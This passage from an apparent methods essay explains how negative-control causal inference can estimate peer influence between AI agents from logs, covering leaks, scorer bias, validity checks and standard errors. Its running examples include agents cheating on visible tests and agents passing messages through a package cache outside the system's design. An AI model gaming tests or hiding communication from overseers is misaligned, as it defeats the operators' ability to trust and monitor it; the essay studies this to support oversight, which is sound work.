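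### Hiding the peer from the scorer

Even if W describes something that happened before contact, the scoring can make it depend on the peer's behaviour. Suppose the analyst gives a model the full log, which includes the peer cheating later on, and asks how careless the focal agent was with its first file. If the cheating affects the rating, W depends on A, even though the focal agent's handling of that file did not.

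Guerra and colleagues found that seeing the peers' statements moved the ratings of Mistral-7B and GPT-4o in opposite directions. The effect can also depend on the questions, since Qwen2.5-7B's ratings showed almost no difference on one set and moved in the same direction as Mistral's on two others. An analyst therefore cannot simply subtract a standard correction.

Blind scoring is safer, as in clinical trials where the person assessing patients does not know who received which treatment. The scorer should see only the passage it is rating, without the peer's messages, later events or the result of the run. It should also rate W and Z in separate requests, because when a model reads both passages at once, one may influence its rating of the other.

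Blind scores can still be poor measurements. With the peers hidden, four open-weight models agreed only weakly about the same answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They gave a high rating to 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% when they could see the correct answer. Guerra and colleagues recommend testing scorers on items of known quality. For agents, an analyst could run a similar model with and without a known instruction about visible tests, then check whether the scorers can tell the resulting texts apart.

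### What only the operator can settle

Some violations may leave no trace in the logs. The agents that used a package cache as a message board communicated through a channel that did not appear in the system's design. If the focal agent can read the peer's private file through such a channel, Z may affect Y directly, even though the analyst's map would still show the file as private.

A hidden prompt can also mention the control itself, as in the earlier case of an operator telling only one agent to write the documentation. If software picks that agent at random in each run, even comparing runs with the same shared context does not help, because one agent skips its documentation exactly when the other writes it. An instruction to announce any skipped documentation to the team would cause a different failure by revealing Z to the focal agent, even if the file stayed private.

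Operators could resolve many of these doubts without publishing their prompts. The most useful disclosure would probably be a fingerprint of each agent's configuration in each run, such as a cryptographic hash, a short code that is the same for identical text and almost certainly different otherwise. The analyst could then compare only runs with matching fingerprints, which would remove confounding from the prompt. The operator would need to fingerprint the fixed text separately from inserted dates and identifiers, or nearly every run would have a unique fingerprint. The inserted fields need their own record, because the experiment with random identifiers showed that they matter too. W and Z would still be necessary for whatever the fingerprint does not cover, such as tool outages and the model's tendencies on particular tasks.

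The operator can best support the exclusion conditions by listing every location that both agents could reach, based on actual network and file access rather than the intended design.

The operator could also answer yes or no to whether any instruction mentions the behaviours chosen as controls. If the operator has an interest in the result, the analyst can include those behaviours in a longer list to hide which ones are the controls. The dates of weight updates, and whether the training used other agents' outputs or a common judge, would show where to divide the logs.

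## Testing the controls and measuring the cost of bad ones

The analyst can use the logs to directly confirm only one of the method's requirements for W and Z, that Z predicts W among runs with the same peer behaviour. In the linear example, regressing W on A and Z gives Z a coefficient of 0.33. If the coefficient from real logs is indistinguishable from zero, Z carries no usable information about how the shared context affects W, and the analyst needs other controls.

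Passing this check does not establish completeness, which the general theorem requires. Completeness is a much stronger condition than a nonzero coefficient, and no observational data can test it. Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *PROXIMALFM*, trained a neural network on simulated data built to satisfy the method's conditions. Even there they could not guarantee completeness, and relied on a rule of thumb that gave W and Z more dimensions than U.

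A bad pair can pass more easily than a good one. Suppose the focal agent picks up the peer's documentation style, so that Z affects W directly and W = U + 0.2Z + noise. Z's coefficient rises from 0.33 to 0.53, which looks like an improvement, but the estimated peer effect moves from the correct 0.3 to 0.425. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) simulates a much stronger link of this kind, in which each unit of Z adds 1.5 to W. The true effect was 0.5, and in the first of four scenarios, three versions of the negative control estimate were off by 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.10 for ordinary adjustment.

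The independence conditions cannot be tested in general, because they hold U fixed and nobody observes U. The linear example shows how complete this ignorance can be. Take the earlier case in which the peer's behaviour moves W by 0.2 per unit, so that W = U + 0.2A + noise, and the true peer effect is 0.3. Now write U* for U + 0.2A. The same data satisfy

W = U* + noise

Y = 0.1A + U* + noise

Z = U* − 0.2A + noise.

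If all the variables are normally distributed, these equations could also describe a second deployment, in which U* really is the shared context, the peer never touches W, and the true effect is 0.1. In that deployment the peer's behaviour lowers Z slightly, which the method allows. Both deployments produce logs with the same distribution, and the method returns 0.1 for both. Choosing between them requires information from outside the logs, such as timestamps or access records.

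### Three leaks, worked through

In general, let the peer's behaviour move W by c per unit, let the shared context move Y by b per unit, and let τ be the true peer effect:

W = U + cA + noise

Y = τA + bU + noise.

Solving the first equation for U and substituting into the second gives

Y = (τ − bc)A + bW + (noise in Y − b × noise in W).

The part in brackets is uncorrelated with A and Z, so the method returns τ − bc. This is the true effect minus the effect of U on Y times the effect of A on W. (If U moves W by d per unit instead of one for one, the subtracted term is bc/d.)

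With τ = 0.3 and b = 1, this gives the 0.1 above for a leak of c = 0.2. The estimate falls to zero at c = 0.3 and to −0.2 at c = 0.5. A leak can therefore hide real influence or reverse its estimated sign, and more runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. A leak can also produce an estimate of influence where there is none, since a true effect of zero with c = −0.2 gives an estimate of 0.2. The same leak biases the estimate more when the shared context affects Y more strongly than W. In the earlier deployment with a hidden line about visible tests, that ratio was 1.75, so if the peer's cheating raised W by 5 percentage points, a true effect of zero would be estimated as −8.75 points.

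At a leak of 0.2, the method also stops being more accurate than ordinary adjustment in this example. Regressing Y on A, W and Z then gives 0.5, which is 0.2 too high, and the negative control estimate is 0.2 too low. The method is less accurate than the raw slope of 0.8 only when the leak exceeds 0.5.

Z can also leak. If the focal agent can see some of the behaviour behind Z and responds to it, then Y = 0.3A + U + 0.1Z + noise. The two equations become 2a + w = 1.7 and a + w = 1.5, so the estimate is 0.2. The same leak biases the estimate more when Z is weaker. If Z reflected the shared context only half as strongly (Z = 0.5U + noise), a leak of 0.1 would lower the estimate to 0.1. A weak Z does not magnify a leak in W, because the formula τ − bc does not involve Z.

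The third failure can occur even when the agents have no contact. Suppose one judge model scores the text for both controls, and some quirk of each run adds the same error to both scores. This error acts like the documentation template that raised both W and Z in an earlier example, so at variance 1 the estimate is again 0.63. An error of variance v raises the covariance of W and Z from 1 to 1 + v, and the estimate becomes (0.3 + 1.6v)/(1 + 2v), which is 0.38 at v = 0.1. As v grows, the estimate approaches the naive estimate of 0.8, because W and Z increasingly measure the judge's error rather than the context.

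Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, derive a bias formula for linear models in which both controls precede the treatment. They treat W as invalid when it affects A or Z, as when the peer reads and copies the focal agent's early work. For that case, the formula gives the same estimate found earlier, 0.05. In their formula, as in τ − bc, the bias from an invalid W is proportional to the effect of U on Y. An invalid W therefore adds little bias when the shared context barely affects the outcome, although the analyst also has little need for W in that case.

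### Traces that bad controls can leave

Some violations become visible if the analyst is willing to assume more than the method itself requires. Suppose W and Z have no connection to either agent's behaviour except through a single factor U. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, call such variables disconnected negative controls. In a linear model they must satisfy

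cov(W, Y) × cov(Z, A) − cov(W, A) × cov(Z, Y) = 0,

which statisticians call a vanishing tetrad. In the linear example both products are 1.3. The failures differ in whether they disturb this equality:

| Case | Estimate (true effect 0.3) | Correlation of Z and W at fixed A | Tetrad difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid controls | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Peer moves W by 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Z moves Y by 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
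| Judge adds a shared error of variance 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Valid controls, and W moves Y by 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The shared judge gives the worst estimate in the table, even though it passes the tetrad check and has the strongest association between the controls. The last row is a false alarm, because an agent's early habits may well carry over into its later behaviour, which the method permits but which makes the tetrad difference nonzero. A nonzero difference is therefore a reason to investigate the pair of controls, but not enough to reject it.

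The screening check that Chen and colleagues applied to clinical notes can catch a shared judge. It uses the odds ratio between two yes-or-no controls, which is the odds of W when Z is present divided by the odds of W when Z is absent. Across runs with different values of U, this ratio should exceed 1 because both controls respond to U. A ratio near 1 suggests that at least one control carries no information about U, and a very high ratio suggests that something besides U, such as a shared judge, links them. Chen and colleagues stop unless the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1 and below a limit the analyst chooses, which they set at 2.

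In the simulation, two scoring models that read the same text gave an interval of 7.9 to 8.4, and the rule rejected the pair. On clinical notes about heart failure, scores from a single model failed with an interval of 2.30 to 2.68, while scores from two different models passed with an interval of 1.15 to 1.38. The two combinations of notes and models that passed in the main clinical results gave estimates with low bias.

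A limit that is too low can reject good controls. In the invented deployment, valid controls have an odds ratio of 1.96. If both controls responded to the hidden line as strongly as cheating does, occurring in 80% of runs with the line and 10% without, the ratio would be 8.8. A limit of 2 would reject them, even though they would be excellent controls. The test suggested earlier for scorers, with and without a known instruction, could help set the limit, because the measured responses determine what ratio valid controls would produce. The check also compares only W with Z, so it gives little or no warning when the peer changes W or when Z changes Y.

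### When several pairs agree

With more than one pair of controls, the analyst can compare the estimates. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen did this with the school grades of 10,264 American students, to estimate how much a one-point rise in friends' average grades raises a student's own later grades. Ordinary regression gave 0.176. With the student's earlier grades as W, the estimate was 0.033 when Z was the earlier grades of friends' friends, and 0.078 when Z was friends' headaches.

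Both estimates are well below the regression result, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The 95% interval for the headache version runs from −0.280 to 0.437, which also includes the regression estimate. More importantly, both versions use the same W. If friends had already influenced one another's grades in the baseline period, W would leak, and in the linear model the resulting error would be the same for any valid Z. In the example with c = 0.2, replacing Z with a weaker control still gives exactly 0.1.

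An overidentification test makes the comparison formal. With two candidates for Z, the remainder Y − aA − wW has to be uncorrelated with A, Z₁ and Z₂, which gives three equations for two unknowns, a and w. The test checks whether one pair of values can satisfy all three, allowing for chance. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the generalized method of moments for estimation, which can handle the extra equations.

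Suppose Z₁ is valid and Z₂ moves Y by 0.1. The equations give 0.3 with Z₁ and 0.2 with Z₂, so the test will eventually reject, but it needs about 3,900 independent runs for an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% level. If both candidates leak by 0.1, both give 0.2, and the test can't detect the error however many runs there are. It also misses a leaking W, because two valid candidates paired with that W both give 0.1. It can miss a faulty judge too, because any number of pairs scored by the same judge can all give 0.63.

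Agreement between estimates from different pairs of controls is more informative when the pairs would fail for different reasons. For example, an analyst might compare an estimate that pairs early formatting habits with formatting in a private file to an estimate based on tool errors from separate servers. If the two clearly disagree, at least one pair or the assumed form of the bridge function is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

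### How quickly the estimates deteriorate

In the supplement to their paper, Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen simulated two kinds of violation on networks of 1,000 units with a true effect of 0.3. In the first, the auxiliary variable behind both controls spread between contacts. Each unit's value included 2%, 10% or 50% of the average value among its direct contacts, and smaller shares from units further away. In the second, an additional hidden factor affected mainly the controls, so that one W and one Z had to reflect two factors. On a network taken from real school friendships, the results were:

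| Violation | Controls spread: bias as share of true effect | Controls spread: coverage of 95% intervals | Extra factor: bias as share of true effect | Extra factor: coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3% | 94% | 4% | 95% |
| Moderate | 34% | 80% | 17% | 89% |
| Large | 81% | 13% | 70% | 49% |

A moderate leak of 10% already removes a third of the effect from the estimate. Still, in the paper's main simulation, where the controls were valid, ordinary regression on a school network of the same size was off by 95% of the true effect. The two designs differ, but this rough comparison suggests that even quite poor controls may leave less bias than no correction. Their 95% intervals are badly misleading, however, since they contain the true effect only 13% of the time.

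On an artificial network with eight contacts per unit and a large spread between contacts, the intervals covered the truth 46% of the time. This coverage is better than in the earlier results partly because the estimates were noisier and the intervals wider. In these simulations, U affected the later behaviour three times as strongly as it affected the controls, so the percentages should not be read as typical effects of bad controls in studies of AI agents.

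### Methods that tolerate some bad controls

An analyst with many candidate controls can allow some to be invalid by making an assumption about how many are. Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, start from a linear model with one valid W and several candidates for Z. They regress W on A and all the candidates, then do the same for Y. Dividing each candidate's coefficient for Y by its coefficient for W estimates how much more strongly the shared context acts on Y than on W. The valid candidates all give the same ratio, so the median ratio is correct if more than half are valid. They then use an adaptive LASSO, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to identify the candidates with no direct effect on Y. They also extend the approach to several candidates for W, again taking a median.

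The linear example might have three candidates, each equal to U plus its own noise. If one of them moves Y by 0.1, the ratios are 1, 1 and 1.5, and the median gives the correct effect of 0.3. If two of them each move Y by 0.1, the ratios are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The median is 1.5, the estimate is 0.2, and the one good candidate looks like the outlier. Rakshit and colleagues give an example with four candidates whose ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 2, where the data provide no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

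This is a serious worry for agents because candidates taken from one repository can easily leak by the same route. If the focal agent can read the whole repository, the peer's naming, formatting and documentation may all reach it.

Economists have studied the same voting problem for instrumental variables. *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (2024) distinguishes the majority rule, under which more than half of the candidates are valid, from the weaker plurality rule, under which the valid candidates form the largest group that agrees on an answer. If the majority rule holds, more than half of the candidates should agree, so data can sometimes refute the rule by showing no such cluster. Finding one does not establish that its members are valid. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* requires the analyst to know a minimum number of valid candidates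 for Z, which may be below half, but not which candidates are valid.

*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) avoids assigning the roles of W and Z. Its method divides the candidates into blocks, sets some aside, and learns a summary of the rest. Given this summary, the blocks set aside no longer help predict A. The method then adjusts for the summary. Repeating this with different splits gives several estimates, and the most common value is correct if the plurality rule holds.

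When the balance is imperfect, Jung bounds the bias by ΓD/(η(1 − η)), where D measures how much the blocks set aside still predict A, η is a lower limit on the probability of either value of A given the summary, and Γ is an unobservable factor. With η = 0.1, the bound is about 11ΓD. The linear example would fail the balance check, since A and Z still have a correlation of 0.33 among runs with the same W. The approach seems better suited to long transcripts, which might capture nearly all of the relevant context, than to a few noisy scores.

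DANCE automates the search for controls. It takes candidates three at a time and tests whether their covariances with one another and with A form vanishing tetrads. For candidates C₁, C₂ and C₃, one tetrad vanishes when cov(C₁, C₂) × cov(C₃, A) = cov(C₁, C₃) × cov(C₂, A). The algorithm then applies the double negative control method to pairs that pass and combines the estimates. Kummerfeld and colleagues prove that this works under strong assumptions. A single hidden factor, which may be a weighted sum of several, must affect every measured variable directly. The model must be linear or categorical, no candidate may cause or result from A or Y, and at least three candidates must be disconnected controls.

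The search would detect some of the earlier failures. If one judge scores two of three candidates, their covariance becomes 2 while the others stay at 1, and the condition fails. If the judge adds the same error to all three, every covariance among them becomes 2 and the condition holds. Three candidates that the peer affects equally also pass. The algorithm would probably discard the focal agent's own earlier shortcuts, which are a natural choice for W, if they make later shortcuts more likely. With a small sample, the test may fail to reject a tetrad that does not vanish, so passing it does not prove that the candidates are valid.

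*Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) drops the completeness condition and bounds the effect even when the data cannot determine the bridge function. In many of its simulated settings, the bounds based on Z were very informative. Such bounds would help an analyst whose controls are valid but too coarse for the number of hidden contexts. They still require valid controls, so they would not help if the peer has changed W.

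### Reporting a range

No check can certify the controls, so the most useful result is a range of estimates under plausible leaks. Cobzaru and colleagues suggest a similar analysis for hidden factors that the controls miss. The analyst draws the unknown strengths of these factors from a plausible distribution, using the associations among measured variables to judge their likely size, and computes the bias for each draw. This method assumes that the controls meet the exclusion conditions, so leaks need a separate calculation.

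Huang and McCartan summarize fragility in one number, the robustness value, which is the smallest violation that could produce a bias of a size the analyst chooses, such as the whole estimate. They measure a violation by the share of remaining variance that a forbidden relationship explains. In their example, they study whether secret-police surveillance reduced individual protest in 206 municipalities in communist Poland. Z is the number of priests secretly working with the police, and W is whether the area was once under Russian occupation.

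The negative control estimate was −0.627 standard deviations, with a robustness value of 0.011, meaning that a violation of that size in the method's assumptions could erase the estimate. Ordinary adjustment gave −0.296, with a robustness value of 0.331. A hidden factor resembling one of the measured covariates, such as wealth or population, would produce a violation of 0.09 to 0.10 for the negative control method, eight or nine times its robustness value, although these benchmarks are very uncertain. An estimate can therefore be statistically significant and still depend on the controls being almost perfect. Huang and McCartan point out that the negative control estimate is not necessarily the more biased of the two, because the robustness values refer to different assumptions and violations can cancel.

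For agents, small experiments can suggest how large the leaks are. To measure the leak into W, an analyst can script a peer, assign its behaviour at random, and record W at the same point and with the same scoring as in the logs. To measure the leak from Z, the analyst can change only the behaviour behind Z, such as the documentation in the peer's private file, and record Y. If the same judge scores W and Z, the analyst can have it score many runs with one fixed task and configuration. Any covariance that remains between W and Z is an estimate of their shared error.

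These experiments can require many runs. In the linear example with the context fixed, measuring the leak into W to within 0.05 takes about 3,100 runs in each of two groups whose peer scores differ by one point. If the scores differ by three points, about 340 runs per group are enough, provided the leak is linear. The same runs could measure the peer effect directly in the test deployment, so measuring leaks is worthwhile only if leaks carry over to the logged deployment better than the peer effect does. That is plausible for a scoring fault but less so for a habit that spreads in conversation.

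The analyst can easily recompute the estimate by replacing W with W − cA and Y with Y − gZ, subtracting any shared error variance from the covariance of W and Z, and solving the two equations again. Here c is the leak from A into W, and g is the leak from Z into Y. If the only leak is into W, the corrected effect is a + cw, using the a and w already estimated.

Take the logs from the start of this section, where the method gives a = 0.1 and w = 1. Suppose experiments suggest that c lies between 0 and 0.3 and g between 0 and 0.1. The corrected effects are:

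| Leak into W (c) | No leak from Z (g = 0) | Leak from Z (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The range is 0.10 to 0.47 before accounting for sampling error. The limits for c and g should come from the ends of the experiments' confidence intervals, because a small experiment can miss a leak.

The report should also state how large a leak would overturn the conclusion. The conclusion that the peer has some positive influence fails once c reaches −0.1, meaning that each unit of the peer's behaviour lowers W by 0.1, which the experiments make unlikely. The conclusion that the influence is small, say below 0.25, fails once c reaches 0.15, which is well inside the plausible range. Someone deciding whether to close the channel between the agents could therefore use these logs as evidence of some influence, but not as evidence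 that it is small.

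## Estimating the effect and its uncertainty

The ranges above treat the estimates of a and w as exact, but with a finite number of runs both have sampling error. Intervals that account for this error are usually much wider than those from ordinary regression.

### Two regressions

If the bridge function is linear, the two-stage least squares routine described earlier is all the analyst needs. With one row of data per run and measured covariates X, such as the operator, the week and the focal agent's role, the steps are:

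1. Regress W on A, Z and X, and save the predicted values of W.
2. Regress Y on A, the predicted W and X. The coefficient of A is the estimated peer effect per unit of A.
3. Compute the standard error from what remains of Y after subtracting the fitted terms, using the actual W and not the predicted one.

A and X must appear in both regressions. If the first leaves out a covariate that the second includes, the errors in the predicted W can correlate with that covariate and bias the estimate.

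The third step is easy to miss when running the regressions by hand. In the linear example, using the predicted W gives a remainder variance of 4/3 instead of the correct 2, so the standard error for 400 runs comes out as 0.08 instead of 0.10. Standard two-stage least squares software makes the correction automatically.

For other shapes of bridge function, Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen give a general version. The analyst chooses a form h(W, A, X; γ), where γ is a list of unknown numbers, and a set of functions η(Z, A, X), with at least one function for each unknown. The estimate of γ solves

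average of {Y − h(W, A, X; γ)} × η(Z, A, X) = 0.

As before, the estimated effect is the average of h(W, a, X; γ) − h(W, a′, X; γ) over all runs. With a linear bridge and η = (1, Z, A, X), this average equals the estimate from the two regressions.

If a second Z adds equations, the generalized method of moments finds the values that bring all the averages as close to zero as possible. A second pass puts more weight on the less noisy equations. The method also estimates the peer effect jointly with the bridge function, so the effect's standard error includes the uncertainty about the bridge function.

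### When a linear bridge is good enough

A linear bridge suits outcomes that average many decisions, such as a quality score or the share of files in which an agent took a shortcut. The values should not be close to either end of the scale, because a rate already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further in that direction.

Effects on counts, such as the number of retries, are often multiplicative. In the earlier example where the average of Y is exp(0.3A + U), a bridge of the form exp(c + aA + wW) has three unknowns, and η = (1, Z, A) gives three equations. With enough data, this bridge recovers the effect of raising A from 0 to 1, which is 0.58. A linear bridge instead gives 0.73, which is the average slope at the values of A that occurred, not the effect of raising A from 0 to 1.

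With yes-or-no actions, the linear bridge's estimate can be biased when the peer effect depends on the shared context. Suppose the peer's cheating raises the focal agent's cheating from 10% to 40% without the hidden line, but only from 80% to 85% with it. The line is in half of the runs, so the true average effect is 17.5 points. With the rates assumed earlier for A, W and Z, the linear bridge gives 14. Now suppose the peer's cheating raises the rate from 50% to 80% when the line is present, but leaves it at 10% when the line is absent. The true average effect is then 15 points, and the estimate is 19. Adding the product A × W to the bridge and A × Z to η gives the true effect in both cases, although the extra unknown makes the estimate noisier.

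A threshold in the response to peers is fairly easy to handle. In the data from Hao and colleagues, accuracy jumped when a second peer was correct, so a bridge could have a separate coefficient for each number of correct peers. This takes more data but no additional controls, because the same terms in A can go into η.

A threshold in the response to the shared context is much worse. Suppose the focal agent always cheats when U is above some level and never below it, and W is U plus normal noise. Averaging any function of W over that noise gives a smooth curve in U, which cannot reproduce the jump, so no bridge function exists. If the chance of cheating rises gradually with U, following a cumulative normal curve, a bridge function exists only when the curve's standard deviation is at least as large as that of the noise in W. More flexible software cannot fix this, but a less noisy W can reduce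 the problem.

### Results from simulations and schools

Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen tested the linear estimator on simulated networks with a true effect of 0.3, drawing 2,000 data sets for each network. The controls were valid and the true bridge function was linear, so the results show how the method performs when its assumptions hold. The table gives errors as a share of the true effect. Total error combines bias and random scatter.

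| Network | Bias | Standard error | Total error | Total error of ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 contacts each, 500 units | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 4 contacts each, 4,000 units | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 8 contacts each, 500 units | 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 8 contacts each, 4,000 units | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

On the sparse network, ordinary regression was off by about 100% of the true effect at every sample size, and its 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. The negative control estimator's intervals contained it 94% to 96% of the time, but with 500 units they were so wide that an effect of this size would be statistically significant in only about a third of samples.

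In the third row, a small study with 500 units and eight contacts each, the negative control estimate was typically further from the truth than the biased regression estimate. One likely reason is that A is an average over contacts, so having more contacts removes much of the individual variation in A that the method depends on.

In the school data described earlier, the correction lowered the estimate from 0.176 to 0.033 or 0.078. It also raised the standard error from 0.015 to 0.049 when Z was friends' friends' grades, and to 0.183 when Z was friends' headaches. Judged by its standard error, the headache version is about as precise as an ordinary regression on 70 students, although the data cover 10,264.

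The analysis removed most of the evidence that friends' grades have an effect, but neither result shows that they have none. The 95% interval for the more precise version runs from −0.063 to 0.129. If its controls are valid, this rules out the regression estimate of 0.176 but not an effect of 0.10, which is more than half as large. The true effect would have to be about 0.14 for this version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 0.51 for the headache version.

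Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen conclude that ordinary regression can be biased by more than 100%. They compare the regression estimate, 0.176, with the two new estimates as if the new ones were exact. If the true effect were 0.10, the bias would be 76%.

### What weak controls cost

The headache version is less precise partly because headaches and grades are only weakly associated. The linear example shows how quickly precision falls as the association weakens. Let W = lU + noise and Z = lU + noise, where the loading l measures how strongly each control reflects the shared context. The bridge function is now 0.3A + W/l, so a small l magnifies the noise in W as well as the signal. The variance of the remainder is therefore 1 + 1/l². A weaker Z contributes a second factor of the same size, so in a large sample of n independent observations the variance of the estimate is approximately (1 + 1/l²)²/n.

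| Loading l | Correlation of W and Z at fixed A | Observations for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 14,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 1 million |

If only one of the controls has a loading of 0.3 and the other keeps a loading of 1, about 2,400 observations are enough.

The formula becomes unreliable when the controls are weak and the sample is small. With loadings of 0.3 and 400 observations, the coefficient of Z in the first regression is typically about 0.9 standard errors from zero. The estimated ratio between the shared context's effects on Y and W then has a denominator close to zero, so the estimate can take almost any value.

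The Anderson–Rubin method from econometrics gives a safer interval. For each pair of a and w, the analyst tests whether Y − aA − wW is uncorrelated with both A and Z. The interval contains every effect a that passes the test with at least one w. When the controls are very weak, the interval can be infinitely wide, which is appropriate because the data then contain almost no information about the effect.

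Agent logs offer an easy remedy for weak loadings because they record many of an agent's small habits. Suppose each formatting habit has a loading of only 0.3, and its noise is independent of the noise in the others. Averaging 11 habits for W and another 11 for Z brings both loadings, relative to noise, back to about 1 and the required sample back to about 400. If one judge model scores all the habits, averaging does not remove the error their scores share.

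### Standard errors when agents are connected

The calculations so far assume independent observations, which is reasonable for separate runs with fresh memory and separately drawn contexts. In a single network, an agent's error may be correlated with its neighbours' errors, which often makes the usual standard error too small.

A network-robust standard error accounts for correlation between agents. Each agent contributes a term to the estimating equations, which is its remainder multiplied by the functions in η. The usual formula sums the squares of these terms. The robust formula also adds the products of terms from different agents, giving less weight to pairs separated by more links and no weight to pairs at or beyond a cutoff. The default cutoff is the logarithm of the number of agents divided by the logarithm of the average number of contacts, which is about five links for 1,000 agents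 with four contacts each.

This works only if dependence fades with distance faster than the number of agents at each distance grows. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen also show that a linear bridge can allow a shorter cutoff. The products for distant pairs average to zero if all the distant agents' data are independent of the focal agent's data once the focal agent's context, treatment and controls are fixed. On a 500-unit network taken from school friendships, 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time with the shorter cutoff, compared with 87% with the default.

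When all the agents on a team can read the same repository, every agent is one link from every other, so distance is not a useful measure. Zhang, Fu and Wang (2026) note in *Difference-in-Differences using Double Negative Controls and Graph Neural Networks* that such a complete network violates a condition of their theory.

The robust formula can fail here without warning. If all pairs get the same weight, the formula includes the square of the sum of all the terms. The estimating equations make that sum zero when there are as many equations as unknowns, so giving every pair a weight of 0.5 would halve the estimated variance, whatever the real dependence. The default cutoff gives these pairs almost no weight, so the standard error is practically the same as for independent agents.

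### What counts as one observation

A model or prompt that is identical in every run neither confounds the estimate nor makes the errors dependent. Even a prompt that varies between deployments may do less harm than expected. In the linear example, the correct bridge function leaves only the noise in Y and W, so runs that share the same U still have independent errors. Errors become dependent when agents share something that the bridge function does not remove, such as a server fault that makes every focal agent in one deployment cheat more, or a peer effect that differs between deployments.

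Disturbances shared by runs in the same deployment can increase the standard error. In the linear example, each run's contribution to the error is proportional to its remainder times A − Z. Suppose the shared disturbances give each factor a correlation of 0.3 between runs in the same deployment. If the two factors are independent of each other, their products have a correlation of 0.09. With 400 runs spread over ten deployments, the variance is then 4.5 times as large as it would be if the runs were independent, and the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.21. Adding more runs from the same ten deployments could not bring it below about 0.19.

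The unit of analysis should be the smallest grouping that shares no unrecorded disturbances with other groupings. If each run starts with fresh memory and its own draw of the context, the unit is the run, even when it contains several pairs of agents. If memory or server faults carry over between runs, the unit is the deployment. If an operator changes one prompt across all deployments at once, the unit is the period covered by each prompt version, and a year of logs might contain only a few units.

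With so few units, formulas that group the errors by unit also tend to give standard errors that are too small. A simple check is to drop one deployment at a time and recalculate the estimate. If dropping one moves the estimate a lot, the result depends mostly on that deployment. Estimating the effect separately within each deployment is not always possible, because Z barely predicts W there if the prompt is the main shared factor and stays constant.

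### Neural estimators

Neural networks can replace the linear bridge when the analyst does not know its shape. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to learn both the bridge function h and a treatment bridge φ. The treatment bridge is a function of Z and the peer's behaviour that reweights the runs so that each peer behaviour appears with the overall mix of contexts.

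In the invented deployment with no peer effect, runs where the peer cheated get a weight of −2.39 if the peer skipped the documentation in its private file and 7.45 if it didn't. The focal agent cheated in 76.4% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The weighted average over these runs is 45%, which matches the focal agent's cheating rate over all runs. The negative weight is odd but legitimate, because it cancels the excess of runs with the hidden line among those where the peer cheated.

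Combining the two functions gives the average outcome under peer behaviour a as

average of h(W, a) over all runs + average of φ(Z, a) × {Y − h(W, a)} over runs with A = a.

If h is correct, the second term is zero on average. If φ is correct, the second term cancels the error in h. The estimate is therefore valid when either function is correct, a property called double robustness. This property protects against choosing the wrong shape for one function, but not against the peer changing W, because both functions depend on the same two controls.

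Bozkurt and colleagues report that their method outperformed competing methods in most tests, some of which used images as the treatment. Handling such complex treatments could be useful if A were the text of a peer's message instead of a yes-or-no label. The theory assumes independent observations, so it suits separate runs better than a single network.

Zhang and colleagues designed an estimator for networks that compares changes over time, as in difference-in-differences, but allows the shared context to affect those changes. A graph neural network summarizes the measured characteristics of each unit and its neighbours, and again only one of the two bridge functions needs to be correct. The method estimates the effect of a unit's own treatment at a given level of exposure to treated neighbours. They also define an effect on other units, which is closer to a peer effect, but do not test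 it in their main simulations.

The true effect in those simulations was 0.5. The new estimator overestimated it by 0.22 with 1,500 units and by 0.19 with 3,000, compared with 0.37 for regression. The bias at 3,000 units, the largest sample, was still nearly 40% of the true effect, and both the bias and the total error were slightly larger than at 2,500 units. Zhang and colleagues interpret the overall decline as evidence that the estimator converges to the truth, but the results at these four sample sizes do not establish that. Their theory also requires the average number of contacts per unit to stay bounded as the network grows, whereas the simulations linked every pair of units with probability 0.5, so the number of contacts grows with the network.

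They then applied the estimator to 1,664 Chinese firms and a 2012 policy that restricted credit to heavily polluting industries. W was the share of a firm's neighbours that the policy covered, and Z was the share among other firms. Firms counted as neighbours if they were in the same industry or in adjacent provinces. This choice of W is hard to defend, because a firm's industry determines both whether the policy covers it and which firms are its neighbours. If U includes the industry, it determines the treatment, so overlap fails. If U leaves it out, W is related to the treatment even when U is held fixed. The same problem arises for agents when an operator assigns roles that determine both what agents do and whom they work with.

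### Can a network learn valid controls?

The method in *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* also learns W and Z themselves from the data. Its main tests compared how well it and other methods predicted outcomes after a change in treatment, using two synthetic data sets on a 28 × 28 grid over 5,000 time steps. On the first data set, its error in the treated region was 0.015, compared with 0.061 for the best competing method. On the second, its error there was 0.066, higher than the 0.027 of a competing method.

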